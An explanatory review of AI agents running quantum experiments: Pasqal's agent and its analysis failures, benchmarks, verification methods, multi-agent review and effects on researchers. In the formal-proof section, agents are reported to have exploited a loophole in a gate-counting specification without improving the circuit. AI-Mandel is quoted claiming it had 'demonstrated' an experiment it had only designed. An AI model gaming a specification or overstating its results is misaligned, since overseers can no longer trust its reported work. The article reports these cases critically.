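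The team then removed the measurement stage and gave the agents clean data. The analysis score of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 46% to 79%. The models were evidently capable of better physics analysis than they produced in a full session, when they also had to plan measurements and track a long history of actions. Some of the gain may come from the clean data being better than the agents' own measurements.

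If the result carries over to Pasqal's agent, giving the bitstrings and the original paper to a fresh session for analysis would be an easy improvement. This might have helped with the unsuitable observable in the second test. It would be less likely to help with the labelling bug, since a fresh session could assume the same wrong order of atoms.

This study isn't fully independent of QIQCBench, because Jiaqi Cai and Siyu Cheng worked on both. It also used a language model as the judge, whereas QIQCBench recalculates answers from the data. The models it tested are older than Pasqal's. But both studies found that agents can carry out much of an experiment and still fail to reach a sound conclusion.

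### What do written instructions add?

Dalyac and colleagues didn't test their agent without its skills, but Ho and Li (2026) ran a similar comparison in *A Protocol-Guided LLM Agent for Quantum Program Synthesis and Execution*. They gave four open models three tasks: calculating the energy of a hydrogen molecule, dividing a ring of eight points into two groups, and telling pictures of coats from pictures of shirts. In half of the 240 trials, the model received a "protocol", a file with rules for the program's format and general requirements from quantum physics. The protocol contained no circuits or answers.

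With the protocol, 119 of 120 trials (99.2%) produced a program that the checking software accepted, compared with 96 of 120 (80.0%) without it. The average number of repairs also fell from 2.56 to 0.75.

Most of this gain probably came from the format rules. Without the protocol, the checker rejected all 120 first submissions, and 87 of them had an unrecognised value in the field for the type of application. The protocol listed the permitted values. Comparing the quality of the results is more informative:

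| Task | Without the protocol | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen energy accurate to about 1 kcal/mol | 16 of 40 trials | 29 of 40 trials |
| Score on the ring, as a share of the best possible | about 0.747 | about 0.747 |
| Accuracy on the pictures | higher for two models | higher for one model |

The fourth model, a version of Qwen, produced the same flawed program in all ten of its guided picture trials. A program for this task turns each picture $x$ into a quantum state $|\phi(x)\rangle$ and compares two pictures by the overlap of their states:

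$$K_{ij} = |\langle\phi(x_i)|\phi(x_j)\rangle|^2$$

The overlap is 1 for identical states and 0 for completely different ones. In Qwen's program, the table of overlaps had rank one, so all its rows were multiples of a single row. Every picture has an overlap of 1 with itself, so every entry in a rank-one table must be 1. The circuit therefore turned every picture into the same state and couldn't distinguish a coat from a shirt. The checker still accepted the program because it used all the inputs and followed the format.

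Ho and Li also ran selected hydrogen programs 210 times on three IBM machines. The average error was about 15 kcal/mol with the protocol and 12 without it, so the better results in simulation didn't carry over to the hardware. The choice of programs differed between the two groups, so this comparison is weaker than the one in simulation.

Zhang and Chen tested a different kind of instruction, a checklist of ways to make programs run faster. It didn't help GPT-5.5 solve any more of their 12 tasks, and the finished programs were no faster on average. But it cut token use from 14.2 million to 8.2 million and the estimated cost from $18.00 to $13.29.

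Pasqal's skills might likewise save effort and prevent formatting mistakes without improving scientific judgment much. They could do more if they describe what counts as evidence, as HERA's recipes do. Zhang and Chen's checklist is only about speed.

### Writing code without a laboratory

The 2025 test in which ChatGPT's programs failed on IBM's hardware is now mainly of historical interest. Ho and Li's 24 selected programs all ran on an IBM machine, even though the models that wrote them were far from the strongest available.

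Current models also do well on textbook problems. *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (Cruz-Benito and Faro, 2026) converted 350 exercises from a Microsoft course for use with Qiskit, IBM's programming library, and tested 16 models on them. Each model had one attempt at each exercise per prompt style and couldn't run its code before submitting it. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 83.1%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.9%.

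The models were better at implementing known algorithms than at translating a new problem into quantum form. On average, they solved 82.1% of the exercises on Simon's algorithm, a standard textbook example, but only 34.4% of those that required expressing a logic puzzle in a form that a quantum search could solve. Pasqal's first two tests differ in a similar way, since one paper supplied a procedure and the other didn't.

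In 43% of the failures, the code ran but produced the wrong quantum state, so a harness would have had no error message to pass back to the model.

The newest results show that simple exercises no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap*, tested 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra solved 98.7% of a standard set of 151 Qiskit tasks and 63.8% of a harder version. According to Cruz-Benito and Faro, the harder version leaves out the import statements and other routine code, so some of the drop may reflect unfamiliarity with the current Qiskit library more than weakness in physics.

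The same team found serious faults in the graders, including their own. On one topic, GPT-6 Astra at first scored 0% because the grader checked quantities the task never asked for. After the team removed those checks, the same answers scored 94.1%. They also found that the current grader for QuanBench, an older benchmark, never runs some of its tests, so a deliberately wrong program can pass. Because a faulty grader can raise or lower scores, it is worth looking at how a benchmark checks answers before comparing models.

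Newer models still fail most open-ended design tasks. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which covers physics engineering in general, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met the engineering requirements in 19% of tasks. They passed 30% of the reimplementation tasks but only 12.5% of the design tasks.

An agent can also write tests for its own code, but *QTestBench* (Terki, Innan and colleagues, 2026) found that such tests are often poor. The study asked five models to write tests for 18 quantum programming tasks and scored each test on whether it ran, accepted correct programs and rejected wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The best model averaged 0.71 on tasks for the PennyLane library and only 0.34 on Qiskit tasks, although almost all the tests ran. One test accepted wrong programs because it never ran them on the official inputs. Another rejected a correct program because it allowed too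 little numerical error.

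## What can catch a wrong result that looks right?

The two mistakes that researchers caught in Pasqal's tests were the unsuitable observable and the false hardware diagnosis. Both came from programs that ran without errors and produced plausible data, so a check for such mistakes must be able to reject a result even when the program runs correctly.

A check on an experiment can answer up to four questions:

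| Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does the code run? | The cloud service rejects a job because the atoms fill too few traps. |
| Does the machine do what the code says? | The laser drifts, so the drive is weaker than the program sets. |
| Does the observable test the claim? | The density is 1/3 whether or not the excited atoms form a pattern. |
| Does the claim follow from the data? | The agent mistakes swapped labels for blockade leakage. |

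Error messages reveal most code that doesn't run. The other three questions require something to compare the result with.

### Emulators and known answers

The Pasqal agent compares its data with an emulation that includes the QPU's noise. This mainly tests whether the QPU ran the code as written. It can't reveal a badly chosen observable, because the agent calculates the same quantity from the emulated and measured bitstrings. Both would give a magnetisation near −1/3, so the result would appear to be confirmed.

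A better test of an observable is to calculate it for data that should fail. The agent could generate 300 artificial bitstrings for 49 atoms, with about a third of the atoms excited at random. The magnetisation would be about −1/3, the same as for a perfect pattern, but the order parameter $|m|$ would be about 0.2 instead of 1. The check takes seconds on a laptop and shows that the magnetisation can't be evidence of the pattern.

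Testing a small register with a known answer would have exposed the swapped labels. Suppose atoms 1 and 2 are at (0, 0) and (4, 3), in micrometres, and atom 3 is far from both at (2, 20). With the 10 µm blockade radius of the graph-colouring test, the laser can excite atom 3 together with either atom 1 or atom 2, but almost never atoms 1 and 2 together. After a pulse just long enough to excite a lone atom, atoms 1 and 3 should both be excited in about 32% of shots.

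Pulser sorts traps from left to right, so the digits arrive in the order 1, 3, 2. A program that reads them as 1, 2, 3 would report atoms 1 and 2 excited together in about 32% of shots, although they are only 5 µm apart. If the bitstrings came from a noiseless emulator, the agent couldn't attribute this result to hardware noise.

This test works only because the atoms' numbers don't follow their left-to-right order. If they did, the test would miss the bug. The test should also run for at least two rounds, because removing atoms can change which digit belongs to which atom.

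### Calculating instead of judging by eye

An agent can also misread a noisy graph. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happens with diamond sensors at MIT. The sensor is a nitrogen-vacancy (NV) centre, a nitrogen atom next to a gap in the diamond's carbon lattice. Researchers vary the frequency of a microwave pulse and look for a dip in the light from the centre, which marks a resonance, but random noise can also produce a dip.

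The team used 96 real measurements. The resonance was inside the scanned range in 24 of them and outside it in the other 72. Three OpenAI models judged every measurement three times at each of four levels of reasoning effort, under three prompts. One prompt gave only the data and the pulse sequence. Another added facts about the equipment, such as the 22% change in light that separates the centre's two states. The strictest prompt also required the model to calculate the expected signal before deciding.

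These are the shares of the empty measurements in which the models wrongly saw a resonance:

| Model | Pulse details only, lowest effort | Pulse details only, highest effort | Equipment facts added, highest effort | Calculation required, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 53.2% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.9% | 45.4% | 2.3% | 0.5% |

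When the models had little information, more reasoning produced more false detections of resonances. For the two newer models, most of the improvement came from the facts about the equipment, and the calculation removed most of the remaining errors. With the calculation, the false-positive rate was at or below 3.7% for every model and effort level.

The models wrote these calculations themselves, so the results don't yet show that a fixed analysis program would work. Isogawa and colleagues tried a fixed rule only afterwards. Counting any dip of at least 13.2% as a resonance sorted all 96 measurements correctly. But they already knew the correct answers, and the margin was small: the deepest false dip was 12.7% and the shallowest real one was 15.4%. A cutoff of 10% would have counted three false dips as resonances. The rule still needs to be tested on new measurements.

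The model may not need a calculation if it can compare measurements. When GPT-5.5 received all 96 measurements in one prompt, it judged 95.8% to 100% of them correctly, presumably because the real dips stood out next to the false ones. Requiring a calculation in this setup gave no consistent advantage.

A fixed program is good at answering the same question repeatedly, but it won't suggest an explanation that nobody has thought of. In one of the MIT team's experiments, the agent didn't consider that its microwave frequency might be slightly off. Its notes included a warning not to treat a successful curve fit as proof of a resonance. The agent applied this warning too broadly and caused the error by ignoring the fit and setting the frequency from the lowest measured point.

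The researchers replayed five moments from that experiment and counted how often the models suggested a calibration error. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested one in 16 of 100 runs at the lowest reasoning effort and in 55 at the second-highest, so more reasoning helped here. The Pasqal agent failed in a similar way when it made its false hardware diagnosis, settling on one plausible cause without finding the real one.

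### Agents that review other agents

Another agent might supply the missing explanation. *Can teams of AI agents make quantum research more reliable?* (Sandle, 2026) covers AgenticOS, a product of the San Francisco company Haiqu that divides a research project among specialised agents and leaves people in control of assumptions and validation. Haiqu reported at the product's launch in May that the cost of one molecular simulation fell from about $30,000 to $25 in internal tests, but this doesn't show whether the results are correct.

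*Demonstration of a Structured Agentic Workflow for Applied Quantum Computing Research* (Dulal, Grandadam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system's agents turn a request into a detailed plan. Critic agents review the drafts, and a person approves the scientific direction. The system then converts the plan into tests that the coding agents can't change. Four Haiqu employees tested the system's reliability.

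The team asked for the energy barrier that a proton crosses when it hops between two water molecules. Within the simplified model they used, the exact answer is 574 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt). The system's quantum method gave 555 meV in a noiseless simulation. The team also ran Claude Code five times with the same Claude model but without Haiqu's system. Claude Code chose a different molecular geometry each time and froze some of the electrons in three runs, although the prompt specified the full electronic space.

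This comparison can't show how much the critic agents contributed. In Haiqu's system, a person approved the geometry and the treatment of the electrons before any coding began, whereas in the other runs people only answered Claude's questions. The prompt for those runs was also confusing, because it first asked for an "active-space" calculation, which treats only some of the electrons in full, and later said to skip active spaces. Dulal and colleagues report only one task and no run on a quantum computer.

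Locked tests also hold the agents to the approved plan even if the plan is wrong. If a researcher had approved the magnetisation as the observable in Pasqal's second test, locked tests would have enforced the mistake.

Stronger evidence comes from a university laboratory. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents chose a research question, developed a theory and tested it on a diamond with many NV centres. GPT-6 acted as principal investigator, whose role was to approve or reject the other agents' work. Claude Fable 5, one of the models in Pasqal's agent, ran the experiment.

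Each NV centre responds slightly differently to a microwave pulse. The agents proved that $L^2+1$ calibration settings are enough to predict the average response to any sequence of up to $L$ pulses that differ only in phase, provided each centre's errors stay constant during a sequence. For three pulses, that means ten settings. They planned to test this by predicting four responses they hadn't used for calibration.

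The principal investigator rejected the first design because ordinary interpolation could have predicted the same four responses, so a successful prediction wouldn't have favoured the new rule. In the revised design, the rule predicted a clear difference among the responses, while interpolation predicted none. The observable in Pasqal's second test needed this kind of review.

The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria, but the principal investigator declared it inconclusive because a control had failed. In that control, shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount should have left the signal unchanged, but the signal changed. It had drifted upwards by 7.6% during the morning and jumped another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. The agents changed the measurement procedure, kept the criteria, and repeated the run for six hours. This time all the controls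 passed, and the measured difference was $40.0 \pm 0.4$ thousandths of a weighted photon count per shot, against a prediction of $39.7 \pm 1.3$.

A similar control would have helped in Pasqal's third test. The agent could have submitted the same graph again with the atoms numbered in a different order. Violations caused by swapped labels would change with the numbering, unlike real blockade leakage.

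Fixing the criteria in advance mattered as much as having a reviewer, because the agents couldn't lower the standard after seeing the data. But this is one study, and Mansouri and colleagues didn't compare the team with a single agent. The principal investigator also saw only written reports, while the raw photon counts stayed on the laboratory computer. Pasqal's researchers found the labelling bug by checking raw shots, so a reviewer who reads only reports could easily miss a similar error.

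### Proving that a program is correct

A mathematical proof can cover every input to a program, while tests cover only the cases that someone runs. It can do this even for a program too large for any existing computer to run or simulate. Proof is especially useful for quantum programs because they are hard to inspect while running. *QEDIA* (2026), which presents a verification system for quantum programs, explains that measurement generally changes the state and that quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state for later study. Such proofs have usually taken people a lot of work.

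Agents can now do much of this work. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, used teams of agents based on Google's Gemini 4 to write quantum programs and prove them correct in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The process has four steps:

1. Researchers write a specification in Lean. It states what the program must do and how to count its cost, with gaps for the program and the proofs.
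2. The agents fill the gaps with a program, its cost, and proofs that both meet the specification.
3. Lean reports any errors, and the agents revise their work.
4. A separate checker runs the finished proof in a clean environment. It rejects the proof if the agents have changed the specification, added an assumption or left a gap.

The central statement is called a Hoare triple, written $\{\Theta\}\,P\,\{\Psi\}$. For an ordinary program $P$, it means that if condition $\Theta$ holds at the start, condition $\Psi$ holds at the end. A quantum state can satisfy a condition partly, to a degree between 0 and 1. The triple therefore becomes an inequality:

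$$\mathbb{E}[\text{starting state} \models \Theta] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{final state} \models \Psi]$$

Each side is the degree to which the state satisfies the condition. The proof works backwards from $\Psi$ to find what must be true before each operation.

The two-gate program for a Bell state, an H on the first qubit followed by a CNOT, shows how this works. Let $\Psi$ be "the two qubits agree", which covers 00 and 11. The CNOT produces these from 00 and 10, so before the CNOT the second qubit must be 0. The H gate doesn't act on the second qubit, so the condition before the H is the same. This proves, without running any shots, that the qubits always agree at the end if the second one starts as 0.

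It also shows how a valid proof can mislead. If both qubits start as 0, a program that does nothing leaves them in agreement, so it meets the same specification without creating any entanglement. Checking that the qubits agree is as weak a test for a Bell state as checking the density is for the 1/3 pattern. A better specification would require the Bell state itself.

### What the agents improved

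Shirobokov and colleagues measured cost as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, a type of gate that is especially expensive on error-corrected quantum computers. The agents reduced it for four tasks:

| Task | Previous cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating arcsine, a step in loading data | more than $1.08 \times 10^8$ | $3.70 \times 10^5$ | more than 290 times |
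| How fusion fuel slows an alpha particle | $5.42 \times 10^{15}$ | $4.59 \times 10^{14}$ | 11.8 times |
| How a light-sensitive molecule moves | $4.98 \times 10^{15}$ | $6.06 \times 10^{14}$ | 8.22 times |
| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | $1.09 \times 10^{12}$ | $4.37 \times 10^{11}$ | 2.49 times |

In a fifth task, searching a list with several queries at once, they reduced the expected number of rounds by up to 2.57 times.

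Formal proof contributed little to the largest reduction. The agents first searched among arcsine circuits that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, which brought the cost down 260-fold to $4.15 \times 10^5$. Proof then allowed them to use gates that are hard to test this way, which reduced the cost by another 11%.

Proof was essential for the three scientific simulations, which are far too large to test. The fusion program models an alpha particle and 218 electrons moving among 216 protons. Its number of steps depends on the strongest interaction that the program has to allow for. The previous method allowed for impossible states in which many electrons sit at the same point. The agents used the fact that at most two electrons can share a point, which cut the number of steps by 12.8 times. Each step needed 1.42 times as many T gates, but the number of qubits also fell from 5,650 to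 4,338:

$$\frac{12.8}{1.42} \times \frac{5650}{4338} \approx 11.7$$

This accounts for almost exactly the reported gain.

Machine-checked proofs also helped the agents work together, because one team could build on another's result without taking it on trust. The teams shared proofs on a wiki and discussed unproved ideas at scheduled online conferences. On average, 39% of the reduction in the resources needed for the three simulations came from ideas that crossed between teams.

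### What a proof leaves open

The agents also found loopholes in the specifications. In one case, they exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates (which act on three qubits) and did not improve the circuit. The proof checker accepts any valid proof, even of the wrong statement, so the researchers and agents had to revise the specifications to close such loopholes.

Even in a sound specification, the researchers' choices affect the result. For the fusion task, they required the program to be correct only for states that electrons can physically occupy, which allowed the largest saving. For the light-sensitive molecule, they required it to be correct for impossible states too, to match earlier work. The agents proved what the researchers asked for, but scientists have to judge whether those are the right calculations for fusion or drug research.

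The proofs also treat every gate as perfect. Shirobokov and colleagues leave error-correcting codes and the physical layout of the qubits for later work. No existing machine can run the fusion program, which needs 4,338 error-corrected qubits and about 106 billion T gates. On a real machine, a proof could show that the data support a conclusion if the noise follows a certain model, but only measurements can show whether the noise follows that model. For example, a noise model for the Tokyo experiment would probably have left out the effect of someone switching on the lights.

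Trying to prove that the analysis assigns each digit to the atom it came from, for any register, could have helped expose Pasqal's labelling bug. But the specification would have to state Pulser's ordering rule correctly, and an agent that had misunderstood the rule could repeat its mistake there. Proving the more obvious property, that the program always returns a valid colouring, wouldn't have exposed the bug, because the repair step makes the colouring valid whatever the QPU measures.

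## Will such agents replace quantum researchers?

Agents already do much of the work of coding and running quantum experiments. In separate projects, they have also chosen research questions, decided what to measure and rejected faulty data. The agents in the Tokyo diamond experiment did all of this, but that is one study. In most other projects, people still supplied the problem or picked out the results worth keeping. So far, agents have changed how researchers spend their time more than they have replaced researchers.

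### What the people using agents expect

Dalyac and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to scientific judgment. Their agent coordinated software and ran the quantum processor well, but was weak at choosing meaningful observables, noticing hidden assumptions and deciding whether a signal supports a claim. They conclude that forming hypotheses, evaluating them and interpreting data "remain irreducibly human", and that the researcher matters more than before.

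Jurczak, their co-author and an investor in Pasqal, divides the work the same way in his Quantonation post. Agents do the "plumbing" between an idea and an experiment, and people supply the judgment. But he thinks the biggest effect may come from people in other fields bringing their own questions to the machines, rather than from automating what specialists already do.

Beatriz Yankelevich, the MIT graduate student whose agents calibrate superconducting chips, describes something like a manager's job. She told OpenAI that she can run several agents on different problems at once. She spends most of her time interpreting results, devising experiments, planning the agents' next steps, reading and writing. She gives the agents narrower goals for new kinds of experiments than for routine measurements.

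The strongest claim comes from Mykola Maksymenko, co-founder and chief technology officer of Haiqu, the company behind AgenticOS. In an interview for *Quantum computing + AI + agents = AGI?* (Koetsier, 2026), he recalled telling his team, "Guys, I think AGI is here." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

*A Quantum Physicist Told His Team 'I Think AGI Is Here.'* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that an agent redid half a year of Maksymenko's doctoral research in a weekend and found a bug he had missed. Finding the bug is more impressive than redoing the work, because an agent that merely copied him would have repeated the bug. But he had already chosen the question and knew roughly what the answer should be, so he could easily tell whether the agent was on track. The model may also have seen the work in training. Maksymenko qualifies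 his claim about AGI as "weak AGI".

His other example is a side project in genomics. Other researchers had announced loading a genome onto a quantum computer. Haiqu's system guessed from the announcement which algorithms they had used, and Maksymenko could soon load a genome, add small mutations and trace them. He agreed when Koetsier compared his couple of days with the original team's three years. The comparison is unfair to that team, which presumably spent part of that time finding out whether the idea would work. Genomics also isn't Maksymenko's field, so he was less able to judge the result than he was with his own doctoral research.

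Dulal and colleagues, from Maksymenko's own company, describe a more modest role for agents. People still approved the protocol, ran the calculations and checked the evidence.

### Choosing a question

Pasqal's agent needed experts in July 2026, as the two failures in its tests show. Those failures can't establish that a task is irreducibly human, and other agents had already done part of the work that Dalyac and colleagues reserve for people.

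The clearest example is AI-Mandel, which Arlt, Gu and Krenn (2025), in *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents*, built to look for interesting ideas in quantum optics. It had no more specific task than that. It works as follows:

1. A "researcher" agent receives three random abstracts from quantum physics and two concepts that another program predicts would be fruitful to combine.
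2. The agent can search the literature. It then drafts three ideas and picks one.
3. A second agent checks whether the idea is new, and a third checks whether it is feasible. Either can send it back with criticism.
4. Another agent translates an accepted idea into instructions for PyTheus, a program that designs optical experiments, and corrects the instructions if PyTheus reports an error.

The system produced 187 ideas and turned 184 of them into designs. All its agents used o4-mini, an OpenAI model much weaker than current ones.

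People then went through the 184 designs, chose the seven they found most interesting, and wrote papers based on two of those. Arlt and colleagues think many of the other ideas could also lead to papers, so the share chosen isn't a success rate. But AI-Mandel's agents judged only novelty and feasibility, and people decided which designs deserved more work. Nobody had yet tested the designs in a laboratory.

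Dalyac and colleagues cite AI-Mandel in their review of earlier work and note that it chooses its own research questions, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion about hypotheses.

*Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that physicists debated the same point at a meeting of the American Physical Society in March 2026. Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. He measured intelligence by a model's number of parameters, which is a weak argument because a larger model isn't necessarily a better researcher. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that asking questions was still entirely a human domain. He argued that language models give the consensus answer, while the best physicists depart from it.

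Ginsberg's claim was too strong if it meant any research question, because AI-Mandel had appeared four months earlier. It is more defensible for *good* questions, since people still had to pick those out from AI-Mandel's output. But Schwartz and Ginsberg each predicted that AI might learn to ask good questions within the next decade.

### Deciding what to measure

Pasqal's agent made its best-known scientific mistake when it kept the mean magnetisation and dropped the order parameter. An agent did better on a similar task in October 2026. *QuantumMatterExplorer* (Nys, Jreissaty and Carrasquilla, 2026) gave the agent only a Hamiltonian and the ranges of its parameters. The agent had to work out which phases exist, where they meet, and which quantities would reveal them.

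The hardest case was a chain of small magnets, each of which can be in state +1, 0 or −1. Other physicists had mapped the chain's phases so recently that the answer was probably not in the models' training data. The agent ran for just under eight hours and identified candidates for three phases, which broadly agreed with the published map.

One of them, the Haldane phase, is a good test of whether an agent can choose an observable. Its average magnetisation is zero at every site, and ordinary correlations between distant sites fade away, much as in a disordered chain. The order becomes visible only if the zeros are removed. In an ideal row such as

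$$+\;\;0\;\;-\;\;+\;\;0\;\;0\;\;-\;\;+$$

the remaining signs alternate perfectly. Physicists can detect this with a quantity called string order:

$$O = -\left\langle S_i\,\exp\!\Big(i\pi\sum_{i<k<j}S_k\Big)\,S_j\right\rangle$$

Here $S_i$ is the state at site $i$. The exponential is +1 if an even number of the sites between $i$ and $j$ are non-zero, and −1 if odd. In a perfectly alternating row, each measurement therefore contributes +1 if both end sites are non-zero and 0 otherwise. The average stays positive however far apart the two sites are, while in an ordinary disordered chain it falls to zero. An agent that measured only the magnetisation would miss this phase.

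This result weakens the case that a person needs to choose the observable, but it doesn't show that newer models avoid the mistake without guidance. Nys and colleagues gave their agent written guidance on exploring phases, which included searching each region for an order parameter or another signature that persists in larger systems. A separate critic agent, which didn't see the main agent's reasoning, reviewed the plan at the start and the conclusions at the end. With the same instructions, Pasqal's agent might have avoided its mistake even with the model it already used.

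The task was also easier in some respects. All the data came from calculations, so the agent didn't have to deal with noise or a limited number of shots. The magnets formed a chain, which is easier to calculate than the two-dimensional array in Pasqal's second test. People still chose the Hamiltonian.

### Running the experiment and interpreting the data

Agents have replaced human work most in coding and running experiments. A researcher in Yankelevich's group can take several days to characterise one standard chip. Agents now do the routine part, though they sometimes need help with weak or noisy signals. Part of running an experiment is interpretation, because someone has to judge whether each measurement is good enough before the next one starts.

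AI-Mandel had trouble interpreting its designs, even when they were good. One design swaps the states of two distant photons. While studying it, Arlt and colleagues noticed by accident that part of it was a new form of quantum teleportation, a way of transferring a quantum state from one place to another. AI-Mandel had not identified it as teleportation. Standard teleportation needs an entangled pair that the two sides share beforehand, but this version used different resources. In its abstract for another idea, AI-Mandel wrote "We demonstrate entanglement swapping", although it had only designed the experiment.

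Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes the opposite mistake in quantum cryptography. The problem was to find an efficient form of unclonable encryption that is secure without extra assumptions. Such encryption hides a message in a quantum state that an attacker can't split into two versions that both become readable once the key is known. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, had tried and failed to solve it a couple of years earlier. After hearing the problem again in a talk, he had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra work on it in two-hour stretches, and he checked and redirected the model between them. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, two professors in California, gave the same model the same problem through a system that helps models propose and criticise solutions.

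Both efforts produced a proof, and the researchers submitted their papers about three hours apart. The model had supplied the core ideas in each case. Shortly before posting, however, Ananth remembered seeing the model's first encryption scheme before. Another group had published essentially the same scheme earlier that year, so the new contribution was the proof that it is as secure as researchers had hoped.

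People had to notice that something was new in the quantum optics case and that a scheme already existed in the cryptography case. Both tasks require knowing the field. Agents may eventually be able to do them, since a more thorough literature search might have found the earlier scheme.

Dalyac and colleagues also cite a June 2026 test, in which M. Malinowski asked AI systems open physics questions, to support the view that even advanced agents lack the unwritten knowledge and physical intuition that discovery requires. The encryption result suggests that this view is already too pessimistic for questions that a proof can settle. Experiments are harder to check, but the Tokyo team's reviewing agent shows that AI can sometimes interpret experimental data critically.

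### Can outsiders run their own experiments?

Jurczak's main evidence that agents open quantum computers to newcomers is a study of literary texts that he ran through Claude. In *QOuLiPo* (Jurczak, 2026), he turned eight works, including Dante's *Inferno* and Galileo's *Dialogo*, into graphs. He divided each work into sections and used a language model to measure how similar the sections were. Each section became a point, with links between similar sections, and atoms on Pasqal's machine in Canada represented the points. The machine then searched for the largest set of sections in which no two were linked, which Jurczak calls the backbone of the book.

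A book can have several equally large backbones, $S_1, \dots, S_m$. Jurczak's new measure, rigidity, is the share of a backbone that belongs to all of them:

$$\rho = \frac{|S_1\cap S_2\cap\dots\cap S_m|}{|S_1|}$$

He illustrates it with a twelve-paragraph text about a day in a coastal town. The text has nine possible backbones of four paragraphs each. Two paragraphs, one about dawn and one about late afternoon, appear in all nine, so $\rho = 2/4 = 0.5$.

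Jurczak claims that with these tools literary scholars and historians could run a QPU from start to finish "without first becoming quantum physicists". He ran registers of 25 to 100 atoms, and the sets the machine found achieved between 84% and 100% of the best possible score. He doesn't claim a speed-up, since an ordinary solver found a best set for each of the eight works in well under a second.

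The study can't establish whether such agents will replace quantum researchers, because its only user was Jurczak. He had co-written the 2020 review that explains how Pasqal's type of machine works, although he writes in his Quantonation post that he came to his view "from outside the field, through books rather than hardware". He may not have needed to know how the machine works to submit the jobs, but that knowledge would have helped him see when a result looked wrong.

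The literary half of the study shows another difficulty. Jurczak measured similarity with three language models, and which of four texts ranked as the most rigid depended on the model. He also set the number of links per section separately for each book, choosing the value at which rigidity discriminated best. His table therefore compares the *Heptaméron*, with 16 neighbours per section and a rigidity of 0.857, to a work by Boethius with 8 neighbours and a rigidity of 0, so part of the difference may come from the settings. Jurczak reports both points, but an agent could run the whole pipeline without an error and leave a newcomer unaware that either one matters.

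The best evidence about outsiders using such agents is still the Delft project, in which an inexperienced user caught several serious errors. Both that project and Jurczak's involved problems that an ordinary computer could check. People without quantum training don't appear to have used such an agent in a controlled trial, so nobody knows how often they would accept a wrong result.

### Producing more and understanding less

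Newcomers may also be the least likely to notice that they have misunderstood something. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do. They cite experiments in which people who had looked up an explanation online mistook access to information for their own knowledge. In another study, students overestimated what they knew after answering test questions with AI assistance.

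Messeri and Crockett consider the risk low when researchers use AI to write code they could have written themselves, and higher when they work outside their own field. People tend to trust AI more there and are less able to tell when a result is too good to be true. If this is right, an agent is safer for a Pasqal physicist who delegates a Pulser program than for the literary scholar Jurczak has in mind, even though the physicist needs it less.

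They also describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists mistake the hypotheses that AI tools can test for all the hypotheses worth testing. This could happen with Pasqal's survey of theory papers. If an agent makes it easy to try the proposals it labelled as runnable, physicists may neglect those that need XY interactions, even if they are more interesting.

Their article is an argument based on psychology and the sociology of science, written before agents could run quantum experiments. It has no data on how often such illusions lead to wrong results in physics. But they expect the problem to outlast today's models and think it may get worse as AI becomes more convincingly human. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but users could then get less practice in looking for them.

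### Whose work would agents take over first?

Whether faster work leads to fewer researchers depends on how much work is waiting. Suppose coding and running take half the time of a project, and an agent cuts that half to a tenth. The project then takes 55% as long, so the same team could finish about 1.8 times as many. A laboratory with a fixed list of experiments could manage with fewer people, while one with a backlog could keep everyone and do more. Pasqal's survey suggests a backlog, even if many of the accepted proposals turn out not to work. Time on the QPU might then become the limit.

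Junior researchers have more reason to worry. Anne Broadbent, who helped introduce the modern framework for unclonable encryption, told Scientific American that AI can feasibly automate the kind of work she would normally give to graduate students. Ananth is glad he is no longer a student and worries about those who are. Ragavan, who is still a student, says the way he does research has changed completely in two months, and that people will have to adapt.

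Yankelevich is also a graduate student, and agents have given her more time for research work that senior scientists usually do. But she wrote the agents' instructions for running and evaluating each measurement. A student who had never made those measurements would have struggled to write the instructions, and would probably find it harder to notice when an agent had accepted a bad measurement.
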